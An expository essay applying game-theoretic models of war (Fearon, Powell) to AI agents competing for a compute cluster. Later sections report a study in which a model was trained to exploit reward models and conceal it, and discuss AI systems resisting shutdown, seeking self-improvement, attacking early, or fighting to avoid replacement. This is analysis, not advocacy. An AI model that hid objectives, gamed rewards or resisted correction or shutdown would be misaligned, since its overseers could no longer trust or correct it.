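| 0.4 | A accepts, B gets 0.6 | A accepts, B gets 0.6 | 0.60 |

If B thinks both types of A are equally likely, it does better on average with the low offer. Half the time, A turns out to be resolved and they fight. Even then, B made no mistake, because it knew the risk and the chance of getting 0.9 was worth it.

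If B knew A's goal, it would offer 0.4 to a resolved A and 0.1 to an unresolved A. Either would accept, so there would be no fight. B would get 0.75 on average instead of 0.65.

A would gain nothing by revealing its goal. If A is resolved, it gets 0.4 whether it fights or accepts B's offer. If A is unresolved, it gets 0.1 when B knows its goal, so it can't do worse by keeping quiet and may do much better. If B thinks there is less than a 40 per cent chance that A is unresolved, the low offer is worth less than 0.6 to B on average, so B makes the safe offer of 0.4. An unresolved A then gets 0.4 for as long as B doesn't find out, and would lose 0.3 by telling the truth.

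A can't solve the problem just by claiming to be resolved. If the claim brought a better offer, an unresolved A would make it too. Fearon proves this for a more general version of the model. When announcements don't themselves affect either side's payoffs, the side making the demand asks for the same amount whatever the other side announces, unless it chooses its demand at random, and the risk of war stays the same.

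He finds the same problem in the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austria-Hungary threatening Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. German leaders knew that Russia would have reason to issue such a warning whether or not it meant to fight.

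States can make their threats more convincing by doing something a bluffer would be reluctant to do, such as mobilising an army. But mobilisation is convincing partly because it might start a war, and only a state willing to fight will readily take that risk. A rational state may therefore risk a war that nobody wants in order to show that it is serious.

This example concerns willingness to fight, whereas Russia's mistake in 1904 was about ability. Fearon suspects that hidden willingness matters more in real crises. When an opponent refuses to back down, leaders often conclude that it cares more than they had thought, but he says he knows of no clear case where they concluded that its army must be stronger. This is his impression of the diplomatic record and not a count, but if he is right, knowing each other's goals would remove the more important kind of uncertainty.

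### When agents reveal their goals anyway

So far A could only make claims about its goal. Suppose instead that A can prove its goal, and that B knows A can. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this case, using sellers who know how good their products are. The seller of the best product proves its quality, because otherwise buyers would assume it was average. Buyers then expect less from the sellers who have stayed silent, so the best of those proves its quality too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller of the worst product is silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its product is the worst.

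The ability to prove resolve can hurt an unresolved A. If a resolved A would prove its resolve, B can infer that a silent A is unresolved and offer it only 0.1. The unresolved A loses its secret without disclosing anything, and it would have been better off if neither type could prove anything.

But in the example, a resolved A has no reason to start this process, since it gets 0.4 either way. The same problem arises in DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, which models a country that knows how strong its army is and a rival that doesn't. By their formulas, a strong country with nothing else to hide gets exactly its war payoff whether or not it proves its strength, so it should be indifferent, although they write that it prefers to provide proof. It would have a reason to do so if the two sides then shared the gain from avoiding war. For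 example, if A and B settled at the middle of their bargaining range, a resolved A would get 0.5. If B still made the only offer and providing proof reduced A's payoff by even 0.01, A wouldn't provide it, and they might fight.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024), an economic theory paper, examines situations like this, where the informed side doesn't benefit from being known because the other side would then give it only the least it would accept.

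Even when the informed side can disclose its information in these situations, many outcomes are possible in equilibrium. In some of them, that side is worse off than if it could not disclose.

Unravelling can fail for other reasons. B may not be sure that A is able to prove its goal, so A's silence might only mean that it can't. Agents may also keep their goals private even when proof is free and everyone knows it is available. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite an example by the economists Kovenock, Morath and Münster, in which two firms bid for a prize and both have to pay their bids, as when companies lobby for the same contract. Each firm knows only what the prize is worth to itself, which could be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium neither firm discloses this value, and each bids half its square. A firm that values the prize at 0.8 bids 0.32 and wins 80 per cent of the time, so it expects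 to gain 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32. If the firm with the lower value agreed to bid nothing, the other could win with a token bid, and the same firm would expect to gain almost 0.64, but each firm would then want to claim the higher value.

Proving one fact to a rival may also reveal another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country where an inspection would reveal both the strength of its army and the army's weak point. The country's rival would launch a surprise attack if it knew the weak point, but wouldn't risk one if it had to guess. A strong country therefore refuses the inspection, and the two go to war if the rival thinks the country is probably weak. An AI agent could face the same choice if it can prove its goal only by handing over its whole neural network, because a rival might also use the network to find ways to trick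 or sabotage the agent.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, an agent discloses its information only to a counterpart that has already bound itself to an agreement. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be resolved or unresolved. Before looking at A's goal, B binds itself to give A 0.45 if A is resolved and 0.15 if not, and to use what it learns for nothing else. Either type of A then gets 0.05 more than it would by keeping quiet. B gets 0.55 or 0.85, an average of 0.70, which is also a gain of 0.05, and they never fight. B has to bind itself first because, once it knew A was unresolved, it would rather offer 0.1. A has to prove which type it is, because otherwise an unresolved A would claim the 0.45.

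They prove that this works in general. Each agent submits a device that can examine the others' devices before deciding what to do. If every device is the expected one, the agents disclose their information and carry out the agreement. If one agent submits something else, the others punish it and tell it nothing. Agents with such devices can sustain any achievable outcome, including ones with no waste, as long as each agent gets at least what it could secure while the others punished it.

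Clifton infers that agents who fail to disclose in this way must be unable to. But the theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists. B would prefer to promise 0.41 and 0.11, and A would prefer more than 0.45 and 0.15. They could fail to agree on the terms of disclosure, just as they could on the prize. Clifton treats this kind of failure as a separate cause of conflict.

### Checking that a disclosed goal is real

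In all these models of disclosure, an agent can stay silent but can't display a false goal. This is a large assumption about software, because A could show B a program with one goal and then run a program with another. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem, and say that neither present AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency their scheme requires.

One proposal is for two agents, A and B, to each put a copy of itself into a secure box. The copies would inspect each other's code and report only what the agents had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. This would protect A's secrets, but B would still need to know that the copy in the box matched the agent it was dealing with. If both agents ran on one company's computers, the company could compare the two programs and confirm that they matched. B would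 then have to trust the company, and would still not know whether A had other copies running elsewhere. Two states that ran their agents on their own hardware might not have anyone they both trusted to make the comparison.

Agents built by different developers might not be able to read each other's devices. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises this objection to schemes that require agents to reveal their source code, and DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that developers would have to coordinate to avoid the problem.

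Even if B has the right program, it still has to work out what A wants, because a neural network doesn't normally contain an explicit list of its utilities. Clifton thinks that for very complex agents, the only way to learn how willing they are to fight may be to run computationally intensive simulations of what they would do in many situations.

Researchers have begun to test whether people can find a goal that a language model is hiding. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated scoring systems used in training would reward, even when users would not want it. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where chocolate didn't belong because it believed these systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing. Four teams then investigated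 the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours and don't disclose it when asked. An AI investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, and stronger training against disclosure made the behaviours harder to find.

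These results give some support to the idea that B could check A's goal if A gives it extensive access, but that access could also expose A's weak points. The investigators were looking for something that researchers had planted, whereas B would need to be confident that A had no hidden goal at all. B would also need to measure how much A wants to avoid a fight. Finding out whether A counts the damage as a loss of 0.1 or 0.4 is much harder than finding out that a model likes to put chocolate in recipes.

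Perfect verification would also tempt developers who would greatly mind the damage from a fight to build agents that wouldn't. If B makes better offers to resolved agents, such an agent could disclose its goal honestly and receive 0.4. If B's developer did the same, both agents would mind fighting less, and the range of bargains they both preferred to a fight would shrink.

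## The view that incentives to fight persist under full information

On the incentive view, two agents can know each other's goals and strength, see a division that both prefer to fighting, and still fight. The usual reason is a commitment problem, in which at least one agent would later gain by breaking the agreement and the other knows it.

### Promises that nobody enforces

The simplest case is the Prisoner's Dilemma on the cluster, where both agents jump the queue and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each by waiting. Even if both promise beforehand to wait, each still gets more points by jumping, whether the other keeps its promise or breaks it, so neither has a reason to keep its own. More talk won't help, because neither agent is mistaken about anything.

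If the cluster's operator took 3 points from any agent that jumped the queue, jumping alone would bring 2 points instead of 5, and both agents would wait. Both would want this rule, since it would raise each agent's payoff from 1 to 3 and neither would ever incur the penalty.

Repeated play can make an operator unnecessary. Suppose the agents play every night, and each values tomorrow's points at a fraction δ of tonight's. Economists call δ the discount factor, and it is higher for more patient agents. Each agent waits until the other jumps, then jumps every night after that. An agent that always waits gets 3 a night, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that jumps gets 5 tonight and 1 on every later night, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Waiting is at least as good if δ is at least one half, so agents that care enough about the future can keep their promises without an operator.

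This doesn't work if both know which night is the last. Neither has anything to lose by jumping on that night, so both will jump then, whatever happened earlier. That means they also have nothing to lose by jumping the night before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier night. Even when there is no last night, both jumping every night is still an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

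Repeated interaction also sustains cooperation only if an agent that holds back now can still punish cheating later. An agent whose rival is about to become much stronger can't count on being able to do so.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out when a shift in strength makes two fully informed sides fight. In his model, the two sides divide something valuable in every period and can't commit to future divisions. Either can start a fight, which destroys some of the value but settles who gets the rest.

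Suppose the two agents compete for the cluster every night, indefinitely, and a night's computing is worth 1. A fight would give the winner the cluster permanently but destroy 20 per cent of its capacity. The studio's agent would win a fight tonight with probability 0.4, but tomorrow it gets an upgrade that permanently raises this to 0.7. Both agents know all of this, and both have a discount factor of 0.95, so all the nights of computing together are worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

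1. The drug company's agent would win a fight tonight with probability 0.6, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6 to it.
2. If it waits, the most it can get tonight is the whole night's computing, which is worth 1.
3. From tomorrow, the studio's agent can get 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 by fighting, so it won't settle for less. That leaves the drug company's agent at most 8.8, which is worth 0.95 × 8.8 = 8.36 tonight.
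4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 9.36. The drug company's agent does better by fighting tonight.

The fight is worth 6.4 to the studio's agent, so fighting gives the two agents a total of 16 out of a possible 20. Both would prefer an agreement that gave the drug company's agent 11 and the studio's agent 9. But under any such agreement, the studio's agent would have to accept about 9.5 from tomorrow onwards, even though it could then get 11.2 by fighting. It would demand better terms, and the drug company's agent can predict this.

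Powell's general condition follows from the same steps. Let B be the value of the whole future, M₁ and M₂ what the rising and declining sides would get by fighting now, and M₁′ what the rising side would get by fighting in the next period. The declining side fights if M₂ is greater than 1 + δ(B − M₁′), the most it can get by waiting. Since B = 1 + δB, this can be rearranged as

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

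The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two parties together would save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 0.95 × 11.2 − 6.4 = 4.24, which exceeds the surplus of 4, so they fight.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole future is worth only 10. Fighting is then worth 4.8 to the drug company's agent and waiting is worth up to 4.96, so it waits if it can get those terms. Before the upgrade, the studio's agent can hand over only tonight's computing, which is a tenth of everything at stake for these less patient agents but a twentieth for the patient ones. Patience therefore makes the agents fight here, although it helps agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

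Peace is easier when fighting is more destructive. If a fight destroyed a quarter of the cluster instead of a fifth, the drug company's agent would wait no matter how patient it was, again provided it got the best terms available.

Political scientists call it a preventive war when a state attacks because its rival is growing stronger. The attacker may expect its rival only to demand more later, not to attack. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) cites the political scientist Graham Allison, who examined 16 modern cases of a rising power challenging a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. Those 12 wars were not necessarily all preventive, since a rising power can also start a war, or the two can fight over something else.

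Powell finds the same mechanism when there is an advantage in striking first. Suppose two equally matched states would each win 65 per cent of the time if they attacked first and 35 per cent if the other did. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, each expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of it from striking first, and no division gives both sides that much. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to attack first, which shifts power towards the rival just as an upgrade would.

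A concession can shift power as well. If a state gives up a mountain pass, its neighbour becomes harder to resist and can ask for more. Fearon showed that this doesn't lead to war if each small concession changes the balance only slightly, because the weakening state prefers to keep conceding. War becomes possible when giving up a small piece of land causes a jump in the other side's chance of winning. In Powell's version, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake and the conceding state makes the offers, war requires a jump of at least 25 percentage points. If the other state makes the offers, very patient states may fight however small the jump is.

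### Prizes that can't be divided, and the cost of guarding them

The agents might also want something they can't split, such as the cluster's only administrator account. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle explain a war, because there might be no division that both sides preferred to fighting. He doubted this happened often, since states can usually offer something else in compensation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with him and adds that the sides could draw lots.

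Powell argues that drawing lots changes the explanation, because it means a peaceful settlement always exists. If the agents are equally matched and a fight destroys a fifth of the account's value, fighting for it is worth 0.4 to each, while tossing a coin for it is worth 0.5. But after the toss, the loser has nothing and could still expect to get 0.4 by fighting, so both agents want to toss the coin only if the loser will have to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if neither can go to court afterwards.

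Powell makes the same argument about agents that enjoy gambling, which Fearon had excluded from his model. Such an agent may turn down every fixed division, but it would prefer a lottery to a war with the same odds, because the lottery avoids the damage of fighting. In Powell's view, fully informed sides that fight over an indivisible prize, or because they like risk, have a commitment problem.

Even without a shift in power, staying at peace may cost more than fighting. Suppose two equal states share an income of 1 a year, and each has to spend 0.15 on arms to deter the other, leaving it 0.35 to live on. If a war destroyed a fifth of their joint income, the winner could stop arming and have 0.8 a year. An even chance of that is worth 0.4 a year, so a patient enough state would rather attack than keep arming forever. Both would do better still if they disarmed and had 0.5 each, but neither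 can trust the other to stay disarmed.

Powell thinks President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that he expected the United States could deter an attack. But he worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. He also worried that the country might have a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment.

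### Britain in 1939

Powell argues that Britain learned what would satisfy Germany and in 1939 chose to fight rather than concede it. If ignorance were the only cause of war, a state that knew exactly what would satisfy its rival would always concede that much, because it would lose less by conceding than by fighting.

War between Britain and Germany became more likely as Britain learned more about Hitler's goals. In 1938, British officials didn't know how much he wanted. After Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards but warned against rushing to conclusions. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying Germany. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British government became increasingly sure that Hitler wanted more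 than it was willing to give. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

But Hitler was unsure what Britain would do. On 25 August he ordered the attack on Poland, then cancelled it less than four hours later, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy wasn't ready to fight. He told Göring that he wanted to see whether he could keep Britain out. On the eve of the invasion he still expected Britain and France not to strike.

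Powell accepts that his reading of this evidence depends on a judgement about what would have happened if both sides had been fully informed. He isn't sure that Hitler would have invaded Poland if he had known Britain would fight, and doubts that Hitler would have started the crisis that spring. But Powell thinks Hitler's ignorance affected only the timing of the war. Hitler had told his commanders that Germany should be ready for a showdown with Britain by 1943 or 1944. In summer 1940, after Britain had rejected his approaches, he attacked it to free himself for expansion in the East.

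Britain and Germany were already at war by 1940, so Hitler's willingness to continue is weaker evidence that he would have started a war with full information. The evidence from Britain is stronger, because Halifax and his colleagues became less willing to settle as they learned more. Their growing reluctance fits a commitment problem, since land in the East would have made Germany stronger and Britain had no reason to believe Germany would then stop.

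Long civil wars are further evidence that ignorance alone does not explain conflict. Seventy of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Fearon observed that after a few years of fighting, each side usually has an accurate idea of the other's strength and resolve. If so, something other than ignorance must keep them fighting, though both sides may still misjudge what an offer would achieve.

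### Power shifts in the laboratory

It is hard to establish from history what leaders knew, but experimenters can tell players the payoffs. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) had pairs of players bargain over a prize of 10 points. Player A proposed a division, and B could accept it or start a war that cost each of them 2 points. At first the players were equally strong, so war left B with 5 − 2 = 3 points. If B accepted, A became stronger, and war would then leave B with 1 point.

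In some rounds A could change its demand after becoming stronger, and in others the computer held A to its original demand. Quek also varied whether the players knew each other's costs of war or knew only that these were between 0 and 4 points. Each player played 17 rounds and received half a dollar for every point earned in nine randomly chosen rounds.

If A can change its demand, A should eventually leave B with only 1 point, so B should fight at once and get 3. If A can't change its demand, A should ask for 7 points and B should accept the remaining 3. The players fought much more often when A could change its demand, while hiding the costs of war made no significant difference to how often they fought. These results support the view that incentives to fight persist under full information. They don't show that private information seldom matters, because the players knew the odds of winning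 and were uncertain only about a small cost.

Abbink and colleagues tested a similar game on students in Nanjing. In each of its two stages, a "rising" player offered a "declining" player part of a pot of 10 tokens. The declining player could accept or fight for all 20 tokens, and if it fought, each player lost 5. The declining player would win a fight with probability 0.8 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second. Fighting in the first stage was worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 in that stage, and its promises about the second weren't binding, so theory predicts a fight in every round of this version. The researchers then changed one feature at a time.

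| Version of the game | Prediction | Declining player fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player's first chance of winning cut to 0.7 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Second-stage offer binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of free conversation before each round | War | 28.9% |
| Same opponent in all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Cost of fighting raised to 9 | Peace | 26.8% |
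| Cost of fighting cut to 1 | War | 71.8% |

The players fought less when the shift in power was smaller, when the second-stage offer was binding, and when fighting cost more. But they fought far less than predicted in some versions and far more in others. In the original game, the declining player chose between a gamble worth 11 tokens on average and a certain offer, often of 10 tokens, so someone who dislikes risk might well take the offer. When cheaper fighting raised the gamble's value to 15, declining players rejected even an offer of 10 in 65.2 per cent of cases.

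Binding offers didn't bring peace, partly because the rising players offered less than the necessary 11 tokens in 42.2 per cent of cases. Even when the offer was high enough, the declining players fought 31.8 per cent of the time.

Conversation worked better than binding offers, although in theory it should have no effect. Many pairs seem to have used it to agree on an equal split, either 5 tokens in each stage or 10 in the first and none in the second. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 66.1 per cent of the time without conversation but only 31.2 per cent of the time with it, even though the rising player could still keep everything in the second stage. This trust didn't lower their average earnings, which were 10.4 tokens with conversation and 10.2 without.

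Human players evidently care about more than tokens. *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses psychological costs and reciprocity to explain behaviour in another experiment on shifting power. An AI agent that wanted only tokens would behave more as the theory predicts. It would always fight in the original game, even after a friendly conversation, but would never reject an adequate binding offer.

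Abbink and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which players fought more preventive wars when the future counted for more. That finding supports Powell's surprising result about patience and suggests that an agent designed to plan far ahead could be more willing to attack a rising rival.

### Goals that make fighting cheap

Some goals, such as spite, leave little to bargain over. An agent is spiteful if it counts another's gain as its own loss. Suppose two evenly matched agents want a prize worth 1, and a fight would do 0.1 of damage to each. If neither is spiteful, a fight is worth 0.4 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4 to fighting.

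Suppose each agent subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. A fight is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to each. An agent that receives a share x gets x − 0.5(1 − x), which is above 0.2 only if x is more than about 0.47, so the bargaining range shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.47–0.53. If each agent cared as much about the other's loss as about its own gain, the range would disappear, because the damage to the other would exactly offset the damage to itself.

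An agent that knows its rival is spiteful can make an offer the rival will accept, if one exists. But spite narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, and knowing about the spite doesn't widen it. A narrower range means a smaller bargaining surplus, so by Powell's condition a smaller shift in power is enough to start a fight.

A developer could accidentally create a spiteful agent by training it in contests and rewarding it for finishing ahead of its rivals, because the agent could learn to value their losses. An agent rewarded only for the computing time it obtained would have less reason to value its rivals' losses.

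An unforgiving agent values punishing anyone who has wronged it. This can be useful, since the threat to jump the queue for ever supports cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But suppose the cluster's log wrongly records a violation on one night in a hundred. If a single recorded violation ends cooperation for good, cooperation has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred nights. Both agents could know each other's goals perfectly and still end up in permanent conflict because of a faulty log. An agent that resumed cooperation after a few nights would deter cheating less strongly but lose much less from a mistake.

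### Fast and uneven growth in AI capability

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Powell's and Fearon's work to conflict between people and AI systems. He considers systems that have goals opposed to humanity's, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. He excludes vastly stronger systems because they would lose so little by fighting that the bargaining model would be of little use in understanding them.

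Goldstein expects such AI systems to grow stronger for three reasons. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough. And AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems, so that each advance speeds up the next. People who expected to be much weaker than AI systems in a few years would then have a reason to attack early, and AI systems that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

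Powell's condition depends on how much the chance of winning changes compared with what both sides would save by not fighting. A model might suddenly learn to solve a kind of puzzle without becoming any better at war. Goldstein notes, when discussing how hard AI systems are to assess, that nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. His evidence makes large shifts in power plausible but doesn't show how large they would be.

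Goldstein also thinks people and AI systems may disagree about things that give one side more power. An AI system with almost any goal could pursue it better if it were allowed to improve itself, and worse if people could switch it off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even limited permission would make the AI somewhat stronger. This is too pessimistic if the improvements are small and gradual, since Fearon found that sides can keep the peace through a series of concessions that each change the balance of power only slightly. Goldstein's worry is more serious if one permitted improvement could lead to a sudden jump in the AI's power.

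Two AI agents would face the same problem only if one grew stronger faster than the other. If both developers upgraded their agents on the same night, each agent's chance of winning might not change. But if the studio's agent got its upgrade a month early, the drug company's agent would have that month to decide whether to attack.

An agent may also fight to protect its own position. Powell describes governments that start wars because victory would help them stay in power, even though both countries would be better off at peace. An AI agent could have a similar reason to fight if it wanted to keep running and expected its developer to replace it unless it won.

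### Can AI agents do better than states?

The incentive view may describe AI agents less well than it describes states, because much of it is about what happens when promises don't bind. States have no authority above them that can make them keep their agreements, but the two agents on the cluster do, since the operator can suspend their accounts and the companies can sue each other. If the operator could hold the studio's agent to the division that gives it 9 and the drug company's agent 11, there would be no reason to fight. AI agents might also be able to show each other the programs that will carry out their promises, which no government can do.

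The agents could also agree to slow the shift in power. Goldstein proposes limits on self-improvement and on how fast AI capabilities grow. Suppose the studio introduces its upgrade in three equal steps, so that its agent's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.7 over three nights instead of one. If the declining side makes the offers, as in Powell's model of preventive war, the drug company's agent can take all the computing on the first three nights and 44 per cent of it afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95, this deal is worth about 10.4 to the drug company's agent, while fighting is worth 9.6. The studio's agent accepts because it would get less by fighting on any of those nights, and it ends up as strong as a single upgrade would have made it.

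This agreement also needs enforcement, because it works only if the studio cannot secretly install the whole upgrade on the first night. It is easier to keep than a promise to share the cluster forever, because the temptation to break it ends once the upgrade is complete. A state that agreed to build its army slowly would face the same suspicion, but its neighbours could count its barracks. Software is harder to observe from outside, so the drug company's agent would need access to the studio's systems or a report from someone it trusted.

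A promise also has to bind the right party. The studio's agent might be built so that it could never break its word, and the drug company's agent might be able to confirm this. But the studio could still replace its agent with one that had promised nothing, so the drug company's agent would need a commitment from the studio as well.

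## When agents come to share goals

The studio's agent needs a binding promise to keep it honest only because it wants the film and doesn't care about the proteins. If it cared about both as much as its counterpart did, it would have no reason to cheat. Reasoning might not lead two agents to the same goal, but they could come to share one in other ways. A developer can give two agents the same goal or make copies of an agent. Agents might also change their own goals, by agreement or because competition forces them to.

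### The same goal about the world

The economist Jacob Marschak began the study of agents with a common goal in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). In a later book, he and Roy Radner defined a team as an organisation whose members have "only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2011). Radner (2018) adds in a dictionary entry that team members also share beliefs, though they make different decisions and may have different information. The theory concerns who in the team should know what, who should decide what, and which rules they should follow.

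Suppose one institute employs both agents on the cluster, and both want to maximize the total value of the completed work. One hour of cluster time is left tonight. Each agent has a job that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4, and each knows only its own job's value. If both submit their jobs, the cluster crashes and they get nothing.

If the agents can't communicate, the best they can do is agree in advance that one of them always submits and the other never does. This is worth 2.5 on average. If each submitted only when its job was worth 4, they would average 2, because half the time they would both submit or both hold back. If they can tell each other what their jobs are worth, and have a rule for ties, they can run the better one, which raises the average to 3.25.

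Neither agent has a reason to lie, because if one exaggerated the value of its job, the cluster might run the worse job, which both agents would count as a loss. The economist Theodore Groves observes that standard team problems involve no incentive problem because there is no conflict of interest. Sharing information therefore resolves disagreements within a team, as the misunderstanding view expects it to do for everyone. But the agents in this example already knew they had the same goal, and what they had to learn was the value of the jobs.

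Agents with the same goal can still come into conflict if they lack the shared beliefs that Radner requires of team members. Two agents might both want to save as many lives as possible, while one is sure that only a vaccine will work and the other is sure that only a malaria drug will. Each could then think it worth damaging the cluster to stop the other from wasting it. Knowing each other's goals wouldn't help, because the dispute is about what will work. Sharing evidence would often settle it, but might not if they disagreed about which evidence to trust.

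### Copies that each want something for themselves

Suppose a developer makes two copies of an agent that wants to keep itself running. Only one unit of energy is left, which can run one copy for another day but would be useless to both if divided. The table compares this goal with a similar one that doesn't refer to the agent that has it.

| Outcome | "That I have the energy": copy 1 | "That I have the energy": copy 2 | "That some copy has the energy": either copy |
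|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 gets the unit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy 2 gets the unit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A fight destroys the unit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first goal, the copies are completely opposed over who gets the unit of energy, because any increase in one's chance of getting it lowers the other's by the same amount. They have nothing to learn about each other's goals, since each can find out what the other wants by examining itself. With the second goal, they both want the same outcome.

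Copies do have one advantage in that they tend to think alike. Vincent Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* asks what an agent should do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin that always makes the same choice. On the cluster, two such twins get 3 each by waiting or 1 each by jumping the queue. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what its twin will do waits. An agent that considers only what its choice will cause still jumps the queue, because it can't cause its twin to do anything. Philosophers disagree about which agent reasons correctly.

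The twins don't have to match perfectly. If they make the same choice with probability r, the first kind of agent expects 3r from waiting and r + 5(1 − r) from jumping. Waiting is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

Thinking alike doesn't help the two copies decide which of them gets the unit of energy, and it may do harm. If both insist on having it, they fight, and if both give way, neither uses it. They need something that distinguishes them, such as a serial number or a coin toss, and a way to hold the loser to the result.

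A single agent can even have conflicting goals at different times. Conitzer imagines a person in a two-day lockdown who can eat an unhealthy cookie each morning. A cookie is worth +1 at once and −3 the next day, but the person cares only about the present day. So on the first day he gains by eating a cookie that will make him worse off on the second. A developer could create the same problem by training an AI agent to care only about today's results.

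### Merging two goals into one

Agents with different goals could also agree to become a team. LessWrong's *values handshakes* quotes an example by the essayist Scott Alexander. Humans build an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, and aliens build one that wants to fill it with thumbtacks. Both AIs know that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they replace themselves with a single successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

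Merging into one successor has advantages over giving each AI half the universe. The successor can use each resource for whichever product it suits better, and no third party can play the two AIs off against each other. Clifton describes a more general version, in which the successor's goal is to carry out a treaty. The agents might not have to merge, though. Caspar Oesterheld argues that distant civilisations would get the full gains from trade if they all maximised the same impartially weighted sum of their goals.

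The case for a weighted sum rests on a theorem that Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He was writing about ethics, and wanted to know how the good of a whole society depends on what is good for each person in it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three assumptions about how to rank lotteries:

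1. The overall ranking follows expected utility theory, so it values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes.
2. Each individual's ranking does the same.
3. If every individual thinks one lottery is at least as good as another, so does the overall ranking. If at least one of them also thinks it is better, the overall ranking puts it higher.

It follows that the overall ranking orders options by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. To see why, suppose two agents are designing a successor. Whenever both agents are indifferent between two lotteries, the successor must be too, so its ranking can depend only on each agent's expected utility. The successor values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, so it must trade one agent's utility against the other's at a constant rate. Both weights are positive because the successor must prefer any option that is better for one agent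 and no worse for the other.

That last step needs the full third assumption. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that Harsanyi's 1955 version assumed only that two options tie in the overall ranking whenever every individual is indifferent between them. A successor could satisfy that condition while giving one of its makers a negative weight, and so work against that maker.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. As Greaves explains, an agent's utility scale isn't fixed, because multiplying all its utilities by ten leaves its preferences unchanged. The agents therefore have to agree on units before "equal weights" has a meaning.

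Suppose the ten hours on the cluster consist of five on a graphics machine and five on a memory machine. An hour on the graphics machine produces 2 units of film or 1 unit of protein results, and an hour on the memory machine produces 1 unit of film or 2 of protein results. Each agent values only its own product, at 1 point per unit. If they split the time on each machine equally, each agent gets 7.5. A successor would do the following:

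| Weight on film | Graphics machine | Memory machine | Film | Protein results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | proteins | proteins | 0 | 15 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | film | proteins | 10 | 10 |
| Above 2/3 | film | film | 15 | 0 |

With a 60–40 mix, each agent gets 10, which is more than it would get if they split the time equally. A 40–60 mix would give them the same result, but with 70–30 the drug company's agent would get nothing. The weights determine how much of one product the successor will give up for the other, not what share of the machines each goal gets. If the drug company's agent measured its results in tenths of a unit, even a 60–40 mix in favour of film would give every hour to the proteins.

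Now suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of the cluster, so that the winner could produce 12 units. If the studio's agent would win with probability 0.6, it can expect 7.2 units from a fight and the drug company's agent can expect 4.8, so both prefer the successor that gives them 10 each. But if the studio's agent would win with probability 0.9, the expected values are 10.8 and 1.2. It would then rather fight than accept 10 each, and the drug company's agent would rather fight than get nothing.

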